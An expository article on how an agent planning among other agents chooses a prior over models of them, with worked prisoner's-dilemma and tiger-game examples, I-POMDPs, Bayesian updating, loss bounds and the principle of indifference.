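# Choosing a prior over models of other agents, and how the choice changes an agent's plans

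## The problem of choosing a prior over other agents

An agent that plans among other agents has to predict what they will do, often without having met them. A driver merging onto a motorway has to predict whether the car behind will brake, and a firm setting a price has to predict how its rivals will respond. In decision theory, the agent lists the ways the others might behave, gives each a probability, and chooses the course of action with the best average result under those probabilities. The probabilities it assigns before seeing the others act are its prior. Researchers have proposed several principles for choosing a prior but have not agreed on one, and the choice can change what the agent does.

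### Payoffs, best responses and beliefs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history of play. The expected utility of a policy is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A best response is a policy with the highest expected utility given what the player believes about the others.

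The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 3 for up and left, 1 for down and right, and 0 otherwise. If Ann thinks Bob will go left with probability 0.9, her expected payoff is 2.7 from up and 0.1 from down. Up is her best response whenever she thinks the probability of left is above one quarter.

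A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Ann and Bob's game has at least two, up with left and down with right. Ann therefore can't predict what Bob will do from the equilibria alone, and she needs a belief about him.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. People do not reliably play the equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times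 in a row in 1950, and the pair did not always defect.

Suppose two players play ten rounds, and one of them, the planner, knows only that its partner is either a grim trigger player or an unconditional defector. The grim trigger player cooperates until the planner first defects and then defects in every later round, while the unconditional defector defects in every round. Against the grim trigger player, the planner's best response is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, for 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Against the defector, its best response is to defect in every round, for 10 points. The planner has no evidence about which partner it faces when it makes its first move, so it has to choose that move based on its prior alone.

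The planner then observes its partner's actions and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model assigned to each action the partner took, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

posterior(m) = prior(m) × P(observed actions | m) ÷ Σ over all models m′ of prior(m′) × P(observed actions | m′)

Suppose an agent has two models of its partner, one in which the partner cooperates in each round with probability 0.9 and one in which it cooperates with probability 0.3. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, one cooperative move raises the probability of the more cooperative model to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9. If the agent starts by giving that model a probability of only 0.1, the same two moves raise it to 0.25 and then 0.5. The sceptical agent always needs two more cooperative moves to reach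 the same probability, but this difference matters less as evidence accumulates. A model that starts with probability zero, however, stays at zero whatever the partner does.

### Why not use an equilibrium, or noise?

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), the computer scientists Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi considered and rejected two obvious ways to avoid putting probabilities on models of other agents.

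One way to choose a prior over other agents is to assume that they all play a Nash equilibrium. Two objections are that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium gives no guidance once the agent suspects that the others are not playing their part of it, as an agent meeting strangers often will.

The other shortcut is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after each observation, and uses it to plan. A POMDP does not represent other agents separately, so their actions must be modeled as random noise in the rule for how the state changes. That rule is usually fixed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point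 out that the agent then cannot improve its model of the others, however long it interacts with them, and that the resulting loss grows as the agent plans further ahead.

### Harsanyi's types

Game theorists already had a way to put probabilities on other players. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) to escape an infinite regress. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, his choice depends on what he expects them to be. It also depends on what he thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, on what he thinks player 2 believes player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, and so on without end. Each step after the first is a probability distribution over the distributions of the step before.

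Harsanyi avoided the regress by combining all of a player's private information into the player's type. In his example, two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. A firm's type records its own costs and finances, and how much it knows about its rival's. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each firm from a joint distribution, which he called R*, and shows each firm only its own. Both firms know R*. Each works out its beliefs about the other by conditioning R* on its own type, so nobody has to write out the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. He suggested picturing each player as a random draw from a hypothetical population of possible players.

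Game theorists call the result a Bayesian game, and the prior can decide its outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which a firm that may be strong or weak considers entering a market. The incumbent doesn't know which type the firm is and must choose whether to fight or accommodate it. If both types enter, the incumbent's payoff is 1 from accommodating, -1 from fighting a strong entrant, and 2 from fighting a weak one. When the prior probability of a strong entrant is 0.6, fighting has an expected payoff of only 0.2, so the incumbent accommodates and both types enter. When that probability is below one third, fighting has a higher expected payoff than accommodating, so this equilibrium disappears even though the payoffs are the same.

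An agent facing strangers needs a source for R*, which the construction doesn't provide. R* is an input that the players are assumed to know. Harsanyi remarked that one can often regard a player's subjective probabilities as estimates of objective long-run frequencies. That helps if there is a real population to count, but it helps less when the population is hypothetical or the other agent is the first of its kind.

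Bayesian games also come with assumptions about how other players behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players are by convention uncertain only about payoffs and one another's beliefs about payoffs, and each player chooses optimally given what they know. The formalism doesn't require this, but a theorist who follows the convention leaves out partners who follow a crude habit or make mistakes.

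### Models as part of the state

The framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed, the interactive POMDP or I-POMDP, has room for such partners. In an ordinary POMDP the agent is uncertain about the state of the physical environment, one element of a set S. In an I-POMDP the agent, i, is uncertain about a pair: the physical state, and the model that describes the other agent, j. Its state space is

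IS_i = S × M_j

where M_j is the set of possible models of j. Each model has three components: the history of what j has observed so far, a function from such histories to probabilities over j's actions, and a description of how the environment supplies j with its observations. The remaining parts of the definition are familiar from the single-agent case: joint actions, a rule for how the physical state changes, a set of observations with their probabilities, and rewards. The agent's prior is then its initial probability distribution over S × M_j.

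Two assumptions keep the agents separate. Agent i can change j's model only by doing something in the world that j observes, and i can only infer that model from the signs of what j does.

An I-POMDP describes the problem from a single agent's viewpoint, whereas Harsanyi described the whole Bayesian game from outside, with one distribution that all the players know. The agent in an I-POMDP has its own prior, which need not match anyone else's. It looks for a best response to what it expects, even if the others' expectations are inconsistent with its own.

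Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide the models in M_j into intentional and subintentional ones. An intentional model, which is a type in Harsanyi's sense, attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, and the planner predicts that agent's actions by solving its decision problem. A subintentional model describes the other agent's behaviour without attributing any of these to it. The simplest gives every action the same probability. A more capable one is a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, a rule for acting in each, and a rule for moving between them. Both partners in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma can be described this way. The unconditional defector needs one state, and the grim trigger player needs two, "not yet provoked" and "provoked", and never returns to the first after entering the second.

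Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi observe in a footnote that there are uncountably many types but only countably many computable models, meaning models that a computer program could carry out. This matters for the prior because no probability distribution can give positive probability to each of uncountably many things. An agent could in principle give some weight to every computable model, but not to every type.

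Intentional models also bring back Harsanyi's regress, since j's beliefs may be about i's models, which include beliefs about j. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress at a finite depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical state only and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. Subintentional models are available at every level above 0. If the agent considers at most M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of M^l single-agent problems, so ten models per level and three levels give about a thousand. An agent with a finite level may also mispredict an opponent who reasons more deeply.

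Nesting also increases the number of priors to choose. An intentional model of j contains j's beliefs about i, so the planner needs a probability distribution over the distributions that j might hold. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, compare this to the hyper-priors of hierarchical statistics, which are priors over the settings of other priors. Any principle for choosing a prior has to cover the higher levels of nesting as well as the lowest, and it is far from obvious that the same principle suits both.

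### The question left open in 2005

The framework specifies how an agent updates its prior and plans with it, but not which prior to start from. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list "the suitable choice of priors over models" among the research issues at the end of their paper. In a footnote, they say they were looking at Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, as a possible way to assign these priors. They also list the issue of how to meet a condition from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer under which beliefs about the alternative models converge.

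Choosing a prior raises three questions that are easily confused. One is which models get any probability at all, known as the support of the prior. Suppose the partner in the ten-round game plays tit for tat, copying the planner's previous move. If the planner defects once and then cooperates, the partner will respond by defecting once and then cooperating, which neither a grim trigger player nor an unconditional defector would do. A planner that has considered only those two models gives this response zero probability, so updating by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Reweighting the two models would not have helped.

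Once the list of models is settled, the planner has to assign each model a weight. Two planners can consider the same models but disagree about how likely they are, as when one gives the grim trigger player probability 0.5 and the other gives it 0.01. Most principles in the literature, such as equal weights or a preference for simple models, are mainly ways to choose the weights, and some are little help in drawing up the list.

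How much an agent's plan depends on its prior is determined as much by the game as by the agent. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the prior has no effect on the best plan. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defecting is worth 1 + 4q and cooperating is worth 3q, so defecting is better for every q. Over ten rounds, the choice of prior can change the best plan.

### Why data may not be enough

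Statisticians often worry little about priors, reasoning that enough data will outweigh them, and people who build agents commonly take the same view. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, note that experimenters usually give every model equal probability. They suggest this may be because beliefs can change so fast after a few observations that the prior appears not to matter.

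The argument works well for a weather forecaster, because a bad prior about rain leads to some bad forecasts but does not change the rain. A planner's prior over other agents, however, determines its first actions, and those actions change how the others behave. The planner may then learn accurately about a situation that it has made worse.

In the ten-round game, for example, suppose the planner thinks a defector is much more likely and opens by defecting. A grim trigger player cooperates in round one and a defector does not, so after one round the planner knows for certain which partner it has, and its beliefs no longer depend on the prior. But if the partner is a grim trigger player, the planner has already provoked it and can now score at most 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points in total, compared with the 32 that were available at the start.

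Albrecht and colleagues found the same effect in less contrived conditions. They ran a Bayesian planner through 78 repeated two-player, two-action games, using ten methods of setting the prior. They varied only the prior's weights and took its support as given, so a partner drawn from the planner's list of models always had its true model on that list. The planner often identified the true model within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Even so, the choice of prior significantly affected long-run payoffs, in plays of a hundred rounds or more. Their explanation is that different priors led to different opening moves, which shaped how the other player adapted, which in turn affected the planner's next moves.

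They also found that the damage is sometimes reversible. A planner that looks far enough ahead may recognise that it opened badly and steer play towards a better outcome. The number of steps it needs to look ahead depends on the game and the partner, and the computation required grows exponentially with that number. Against a grim trigger player, no amount of looking ahead helps once the planner has defected, because no sequence of moves restores cooperation.

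## How the prior determines the plan

Finding the plan with the best average payoff is harder over many rounds than in one, because the planner learns as it plays. The calculation has to account for the new beliefs the planner will hold and act on in later rounds.

### The calculation

Let b(m) be the planner's current probability for model m, and let m(a | h) be the probability of action a after history h under model m. When the partner takes action a after history h, the planner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief to b′, where b′(m) is proportional to b(m) × m(a | h).

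The planner's own actions affect what it can learn about its partner because they are part of the history h. A grim trigger player, for example, cooperates after some histories and defects after others, so the planner's actions determine which of its predictions about the partner it can test. The actions themselves are not evidence about the partner, because the planner chose them.

Now let V_n(h, b) be the highest expected payoff that the planner can get from the last n rounds, given history h and belief b. If u(x, a) is its payoff in one round when it plays x and its partner plays a, then

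V_n(h, b) = max over x of Σ_m b(m) Σ_a m(a | h) × [u(x, a) + V_(n−1)(h′, b′)]

Here h′ is the history with the new pair of actions added, b′ is the updated belief, and V_0 is zero because no rounds remain. The square brackets contain the payoff from this round plus the value of the remaining rounds. The planner averages that sum over the partner's possible actions and over the models, then picks the x with the highest average. It works backwards from the last round.

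In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin (2025) derive an equation of this form for an agent that moves through a changing environment among several other agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's value equation for I-POMDPs has the same structure, but its belief also covers the physical state.

Because the updated belief b′ appears on the right-hand side, the planner accounts for what it will learn. An action that gives up immediate reward can be the best one if the planner would learn from the partner's response how to play the later rounds. Planning this way takes a lot of computation, because two players with two actions each can produce 4^10 (about a million) histories in ten rounds.

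Forming a belief and acting well on it are separate steps. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that language models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had responded optimally to the beliefs decoded from their internal states.

### The ten-round example in full

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose the planner's prior gives probability p to a partner that plays grim trigger and 1 − p to one that always defects.

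Suppose the planner cooperates in round one. If its partner is a grim trigger player, it can go on to score the full 32 points. If its partner is a defector, it gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine. The expected total is

32p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 23p

If the planner defects in round one, it scores 14 against a grim trigger player and 10 against a defector. The expected total is

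14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p

Cooperating is better when p is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. The threshold is so low because an agent loses only one point by cooperating with a defector but loses 18 by defecting against a grim trigger player.

The partner's first move reveals its type whatever the planner does, so the planner learns nothing extra by cooperating. It cooperates to keep future cooperation available in case the partner is a grim trigger player. Two planners with p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 will agree completely about their partner after one round, but if it is a grim trigger player, the first will have defected and will finish with 14 points, while the second will have cooperated and will finish with 32.

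The same calculation works for a game of T rounds, where T is at least 2. Cooperating first earns 3T + 2 against the grim trigger player and T − 1 against the defector, while defecting first earns T + 4 and T. The threshold is

p > 1/(2T − 1)

The planner needs p above 1/3 in a two-round game but only above 1/199 in a hundred-round game. In a longer game, fewer priors therefore lead to the wrong opening against a grim trigger player. But the wrong opening loses 2T − 2 points over T rounds, which is 198 points in a hundred-round game.

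The threshold also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. A planner that looks only h rounds ahead chooses its first move as if the game had h rounds, so its threshold is 1/(2h − 1) for h of 2 or more. With p = 0.1, a planner that looks five rounds ahead defects and one that looks six rounds ahead cooperates. A planner that looks only one round ahead defects whatever its prior. This is one way a longer planning horizon can make the prior matter more, as it sometimes did in the experiments of Albrecht and colleagues.

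Zhu and Lin also describe a method that takes less computation, in which the planner holds its belief fixed while it plans, takes one action, updates, and plans again. They note that this method can lead to worse plans because it ignores how future observations will change the belief. In the ten-round game, such a planner assumes that an unprovoked partner cooperates with probability p in every round, independently of the partner's earlier moves. It values each round of cooperation at 3p, compared with 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates only if p is above one third, however long the game is. With p = 0.3, it defects and loses 4.7 points on average compared with a planner that anticipates its own learning, so a prior that is harmless with exact planning can still lead to losses with an approximation.

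### Why irreversible mistakes matter more than slow learning

Suppose the cooperative partner plays tit for tat instead of grim trigger. The best total against it is still 32. If the planner defects in round one, cooperates in round two while the partner retaliates, cooperates for the next seven rounds, and defects in the last, its total is 5 + 0 + 21 + 5 = 31.

| Planner's first move | Against grim trigger | Against tit for tat | Against the defector |
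|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 32 | 32 | 9 |
| Defect | 14 | 31 | 10 |

With tit for tat in place of grim trigger, the threshold rises from 1/19 to 1/2, and a wrong first move loses the planner one point against either partner. The 1/2 threshold and the one-point loss are the same in any game of three rounds or more. The planner learns equally fast in the two versions, since one round is enough to identify the partner, but it can restore cooperation after a defection only with the tit for tat player, by giving up one point.

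An irreversible mistake reduces the planner's reward in every remaining round, even when its beliefs are correct, while slow learning reduces it in each round only until those beliefs improve.

Playing for longer does not solve the problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with an endless game and two possible grim trigger partners. With one partner, the planner earns 2 points per round as long as it always plays its first action. With the other, it earns the same for always playing its second. After a single deviation, either partner switches for good to a move that pays the planner 1. Whichever action the planner tries first, it permanently lowers its payoff with one of the two partners. The most it can guarantee is an average of 1.5 points per round against each, by choosing an action at random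 and keeping to it. Its regret, the payoff it loses compared with the best policy against the partner it meets, is half a point per round forever.

Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such partners may seem unrealistic when both sides want to cooperate. They add that an agent might reasonably fall back on a safe but inferior strategy if its partner behaves unexpectedly at the start.

They contrast these partners with "flexible" ones. Against a flexible partner, the planner can get a good estimate of a strategy's long-run payoff by trying it for a limited time, whatever the planner has done before, so early mistakes have no lasting effect on what the planner can earn.

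Many partners that learn fall between the two extremes. A partner using fictitious play, for example, best-responds to the frequencies of the planner's past actions. In Loftin and Oliehoek's example, if the planner has played the wrong action for n rounds, it has to play the right one for n + 1 rounds before such a partner follows. The planner can undo its mistake, but this takes longer the longer the mistake lasted.

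A prior can also do lasting harm where every mistake is reversible, if it keeps the planner from running the test that would correct the prior. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, had a Bayesian planner play the repeated prisoner's dilemma while looking up to eight rounds ahead. It soon learned to cooperate with tit for tat, and with a partner that defects at first and cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row, but never with a partner that required three. Poland and Hutter explain that the planner gave such a partner too little probability, and would have had to look much further ahead for trying three cooperative moves to seem worthwhile.

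In the ten-round game, a patient planner whose partner requires three cooperative moves scores three zeros, then 6 × 3 + 5 = 23 points. If the partner is an unconditional defector, cooperating three times as a test leaves the planner with 7 points instead of 10. The test is worth making only if the planner gives the first kind of partner a probability above 3/16. A planner below that threshold defects throughout and sees only defections, which both models predict, so its belief never changes.

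### Where the plan switches

The thresholds in these examples follow from a general property of expected value. Let π be a complete policy, including its responses to everything the partner might do, and let U(π, m) be its expected total payoff against model m. The value of this policy under prior b is

V(π, b) = Σ_m b(m) × U(π, m)

U(π, m) does not depend on the prior, so the value of a fixed policy is linear in b. With two models, each policy's value is a straight line in p. The planner picks the policy whose line is highest at its prior, so the value of the best plan is the upper edge of these lines. This edge is piecewise linear (made of straight segments) and convex (its slope never decreases as p increases). The best plan stays the same along a segment and switches at a corner.

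In the ten-round game, a deterministic policy specifies an action after every possible sequence of the partner's moves. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences, so there are 2^1023 policies. But only two lines reach the upper edge, 10 + 4p and 9 + 23p, and they cross at p = 1/19.

Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik proved in 1973 that the optimal value of any finite-horizon POMDP is piecewise linear and convex in the belief. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that the infinite-horizon value is still convex but may not consist of finitely many linear pieces, although finitely many can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended the finite-horizon argument to I-POMDPs with a finite depth of nested beliefs, so an algorithm can store a finite set of linear pieces instead of computing a separate value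 for every belief.

Convexity also means that information never lowers the planner's expected payoff. If the planner learned its partner's type before round one, it would expect 32p + 10(1 − p) points. That is higher than the expected payoff of the best plan made without this information, by 18p when p is below 1/19 and by 1 − p when p is above it. Uncertainty therefore lowers the planner's expected payoff by less than one point, as long as p is the true frequency of grim trigger players. A planner that is wrongly confident that its partner is a defector can lose 18 points.

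A planner that doubts its prior can check how much the probabilities would have to change before a different choice became best. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* (Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs, 1968) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest such change. A planner with p = 0.5 would have to lower p by about 0.45 before it preferred to defect, while one with p = 0.04 would have to raise it by only 0.013 before it preferred to cooperate.

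Distance to the crossing point alone can mislead, because the two plans have almost the same value near it. In *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* (1969), Pierce and Folks therefore looked for the nearest prior at which switching plans would gain some fixed amount. If that amount is one point, the planner that defects at p = 0.04 would gain it by switching if the true probability were 2/19, or about 0.105. The planner that cooperates could gain a point by switching only if there were no grim trigger players. By this test, cooperating is much safer for anyone unsure of p.

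### A limit on what a wrong prior can cost

Linearity also gives a general bound on the loss from using a wrong prior. Suppose the partner is drawn from a distribution q, but the planner uses the prior b. The total variation distance TV(b, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that b and q give to any event. With two models, it is the difference between the two values of p. Let R be the payoff range, the gap between the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can get against any of the models.

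Replacing q with b moves at most TV(b, q) of probability from some models to others, and each unit of probability moved changes the value of a fixed policy by at most R. For any policy π, therefore,

|V(π, b) − V(π, q)| ≤ R × TV(b, q)

Let π_b be the best policy under b and π_q the best under q. The planner's expected loss from using the wrong prior splits into three parts:

V(π_q, q) − V(π_b, q) = [V(π_q, q) − V(π_q, b)] + [V(π_q, b) − V(π_b, b)] + [V(π_b, b) − V(π_b, q)]

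The middle bracket is never positive, because π_b is the best policy under b. Each of the other two is at most R × TV(b, q). The loss is therefore at most

2 × R × TV(b, q)

No smaller multiple of R × TV(b, q) bounds the loss in every case. Suppose an agent wins R for guessing a coin toss correctly and nothing otherwise. It thinks the coin is fair and guesses tails, but heads really has probability q > 1/2. Its expected loss is (2q − 1) × R, which equals the limit.

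The loss is usually much smaller than this limit. Expected totals in the ten-round game run from 0, for always cooperating with a defector, to 32. If the planner's prior gives grim trigger a probability of p = 0.04 and grim trigger players make up 6% of the population, the limit is 2 × 32 × 0.02 = 1.28 points, while the expected loss is 0.14.

The limit is more useful for a population of partners than for a single one. Against a single partner, q gives that partner's model probability 1, so the distance from b is 1 minus the prior probability of that model. For a planner with p = 0.04 that meets a grim trigger player, the limit is about 61 points, which is more than anyone can score in the whole game.

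The derivation assumes the planner finds the exact best policy under its prior. Thompson sampling is a popular shortcut. At each step, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied how sensitive this method is to the prior in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. If those averages lie between 0 and 1 and the agent makes H choices, a wrong prior changes its expected total reward by at most 2 × H² × TV. For an exact planner whose payoffs lie in the same range, R is at most H, so the limit is 2 × H × TV.

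The extra factor of H arises because a wrong prior can change the sampled action at every step, and each change can alter the rest of the interaction. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed cases that come within a constant factor of their limit, so a better proof could not remove the factor of H. They also note that some Bayesian rules have no such guarantee. If an agent always chooses a particular option whenever its prior gives that option any chance of being the best, an arbitrarily small change in the prior can change everything it does.

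The limit is also useless if payoffs are unbounded. Kadane and Chuang (1978), in *Stable Decision Problems*, proved that small errors in the prior do little harm when losses are bounded and vary smoothly enough with the unknown quantity. They also proved that this fails for squared error over all real numbers, whatever the prior. Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, gives an example that goes back to them. An agent guesses a number and loses the square of its error, so its best guess is the mean of its prior. If it moves 1% of its probability to 10,000, its best guess rises by about 100. Moving 0.1% to 1,000,000 raises it by about 1,000, although the change in the prior is ten times smaller. Games with a fixed number of rounds and fixed payoffs do not have this problem, but a planner that gives a tiny probability to an enormous payoff comes close to it.

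### A prior over another agent's beliefs

When the partner is itself a planner, the prior has to cover what the partner believes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a two-agent version of the tiger game, a standard test problem for POMDPs. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Agents i and j share the doors and have the same choices. Each can open a door, which scores 10 points for finding the prize and −100 for finding the tiger, or listen for a growl, which scores −1. The growl correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, so j's actions affect i only by making what i has heard out of date.

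Agent i knows everything about j except the probability j assigns to the tiger being on the left. To predict j's action, i solves j's decision problem for each probability j might assign. With one step left, j opens the left door only if that probability is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, opening the left door has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. By symmetry, j opens the right door only if the probability is above 0.9.

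Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare two priors for i. In both, i has no idea where the tiger is. If i is certain that j's belief is 0.5, it predicts that j will listen. If i instead spreads its probability evenly over every belief that j could hold, one tenth of that probability falls below 0.1 and one tenth above 0.9. Agent i then expects j to open the left door one time in ten, open the right door one time in ten, and listen the rest of the time. Because i now predicts that j will open a door one time in five, the even spread is less neutral than it may look.

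That prediction changes how much i can rely on its own evidence. Suppose i hears two growls in a row from the left. If j never opens a door, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.97, and opening the right door is worth about 6.7 points. If j opens a door one time in five and i has no other clue to what j did, the probability is 0.95 and the same action is worth about 4.8 points.

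In the full game, i also hears creaks that usually reveal whether j has opened a door. It never observes j's belief, but it keeps revising its estimate of that belief by working out what j would probably have heard and how j would have updated. If i listens once in a three-step game that starts from the even spread, and hears a growl from the left and no creak, it puts the probability that j will listen at 0.966. A planner that treats j as fixed noise still puts it at 0.8.

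## Equal weights and maximum entropy

The even spread over j's beliefs in the tiger game follows the principle of indifference, which tells an agent to give possibilities equal probabilities when it has no reason to think one likelier than another, so each of n models gets 1/n. Albrecht and colleagues used this prior as the baseline for the nine others they tested. Harsanyi (1983) returned to the question he had left open with R* in *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses*. He argued that Bayesian decision theory needs rational criteria for choosing priors, and the criteria he discussed included indifference, maximum entropy and a ranking of hypotheses by simplicity.

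In the ten-round game, the principle of indifference assigns a probability of 1/2 each to the grim trigger player and the defector. Cooperating first then has an expected score of 20.5 points and defecting first has 12, so the planner cooperates first.

### The list of models decides the weights

Now suppose the planner's designer lists 20 versions of the defector, all of which defect in every round. One defects out of greed, another out of distrust, and another is a controller with a spare state that changes nothing. There are now 21 models, so equal weights give grim trigger a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is below the threshold of 1/19. Defecting first has an expected value of 10.19 points and cooperating first 10.10, so the planner defects. If its partner is a grim trigger player, it finishes with 14 points instead of 32. The longer list changes the plan even though the planner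 has learned nothing new about its partner.

Longer lists arise when a model has adjustable numbers. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) simulates a school bully who has to predict how a teacher will punish him. Three weights describe each possible teacher: how much she cares about the bully, an onlooker and the victim. If the weights vary in steps of 0.5, there are 6 possible teachers; in steps of 0.1 there are 66, and in steps of 0.01 there are 5,151. Yet the 66 teachers behave in only four or five different ways towards any given bully. Giving the 66 teachers equal prior probability would make the probability of each way of behaving proportional to the number of teachers who happen to behave that way.

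### Merging models that behave alike

An obvious fix is to count behaviours instead of descriptions. *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence* (Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) groups the other agent's models into classes whose members behave identically. The purpose is computational. The grouping makes the infinite state space of an I-POMDP finite, so that an algorithm can solve the I-POMDP exactly.

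Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, call two models behaviourally equivalent if solving them gives the same behaviour. The planner keeps one model from each class of equivalent models and gives it the total probability of the class. They prove that this leaves the planner's best plan unchanged.

Merging preserves the plan, so it doesn't correct the mistake. The 20 defectors become one defector with probability 20/21, and the planner still defects. To get back to probability 1/2 for each model, the planner has to merge first and then assign equal weights. Reassigning the weights is a new choice of prior, which the theorem doesn't justify.

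The tiger game shows how much the order matters. With one step left, equal weight on every belief that j could hold gives a one in five chance that j will open a door. But those beliefs produce only three behaviours: opening the left door, listening, and opening the right door. Equal weight on every behaviour raises the chance to two in three. After two growls from the left and no other clue, opening the right door is then worth about −0.9 points to agent i, barely better than listening, instead of 4.8. Both priors follow from indifference, and it's hard to say which better represents ignorance.

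Merging also does not combine models that are almost the same. For example, a partner might defect in every round, except that it cooperates in round ten if the planner's first nine moves match one particular sequence with at least five cooperative moves. Following the sequence earns the planner at most 4 + 5 = 9 points, while defecting throughout earns 10, so the planner should always defect. There are 256 such sequences, so there are 256 such partners, and no two are behaviourally equivalent. If these partners and grim trigger all get equal weight, grim trigger gets 1/257.

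Pynadath and Marsella have a coarser test, which merges two models if the planner loses nothing by planning for one when the other is true. A looser version allows losses up to a fixed limit. The test would collapse the 256 partners into one, but it would also merge grim trigger with tit for tat, since the same plan earns 32 points against either. Two models that are interchangeable when the planner is sure of its partner can still call for different plans when it is unsure. As the previous section showed, the planner should cooperate first if grim trigger has a probability above 1/19, but if tit for tat replaces it, the threshold is 1/2. If the merged class had a probability of 0.3, the planner's first move would depend on which of the two it had kept as the representative.

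### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent that knows nothing about its partner could express this in at least three ways. It could use the simplest subintentional model, which gives all of the partner's actions equal probability and which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the no-information model. It could put equal weights on a list of models. Or it could use fictitious play, which assumes that the partner draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution and puts a prior, usually a Dirichlet distribution, over that distribution.

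In the ten-round game all three predict the partner's first move identically, but they lead to different plans.

| Prior | Chance of cooperation in round one | Chance in round two, if both cooperated in round one | Planner's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-information model | 1/2 | 1/2 | Defect |
| Equal weights on grim trigger and the defector | 1/2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Fictitious play, flat Dirichlet prior | 1/2 | 2/3 | Defect |

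The no-information planner never learns, because it has only one model and no observation can shift probability to another. The fictitious-play planner learns how often its partner cooperates, but assumes that its own moves don't affect this. Under that assumption, defecting is better in every round, as it is in a one-round game, so the planner always defects, whatever it observes. It would provoke a grim trigger player into defecting permanently, and then correctly conclude that its partner mostly defects.

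Equal weights can also prevent learning if the list of models is long enough. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to every deterministic policy the partner could have. There are 2^1023 of these, as many as the planner has itself. After any history, exactly half of the policies that fit it cooperate next and half defect. The planner therefore predicts cooperation with probability 1/2 after nine cooperative moves in a row, just as it did at the start. These are the same predictions it would make with the no-information model. A planner can learn from experience only if its prior favours some patterns of behaviour over others.

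### Pseudo-counts

A Dirichlet prior has one positive number α_a for each action a. If the other agent has taken action a n_a times in N moves, the planner predicts

P(next action is a) = (n_a + α_a) ÷ (N + Σ α)

where the sum runs over all the actions. The numbers α_a work like imaginary past observations, so statisticians call them pseudo-counts. Their ratio sets the first prediction and their total sets how slowly the prediction changes. With two pseudo-counts, one for each action, ten cooperative moves in a row raise the predicted chance of an eleventh from 1/2 to 11/12, or 0.92. With 100, split 50 and 50, the same ten moves raise it only to 60/110, or 0.55.

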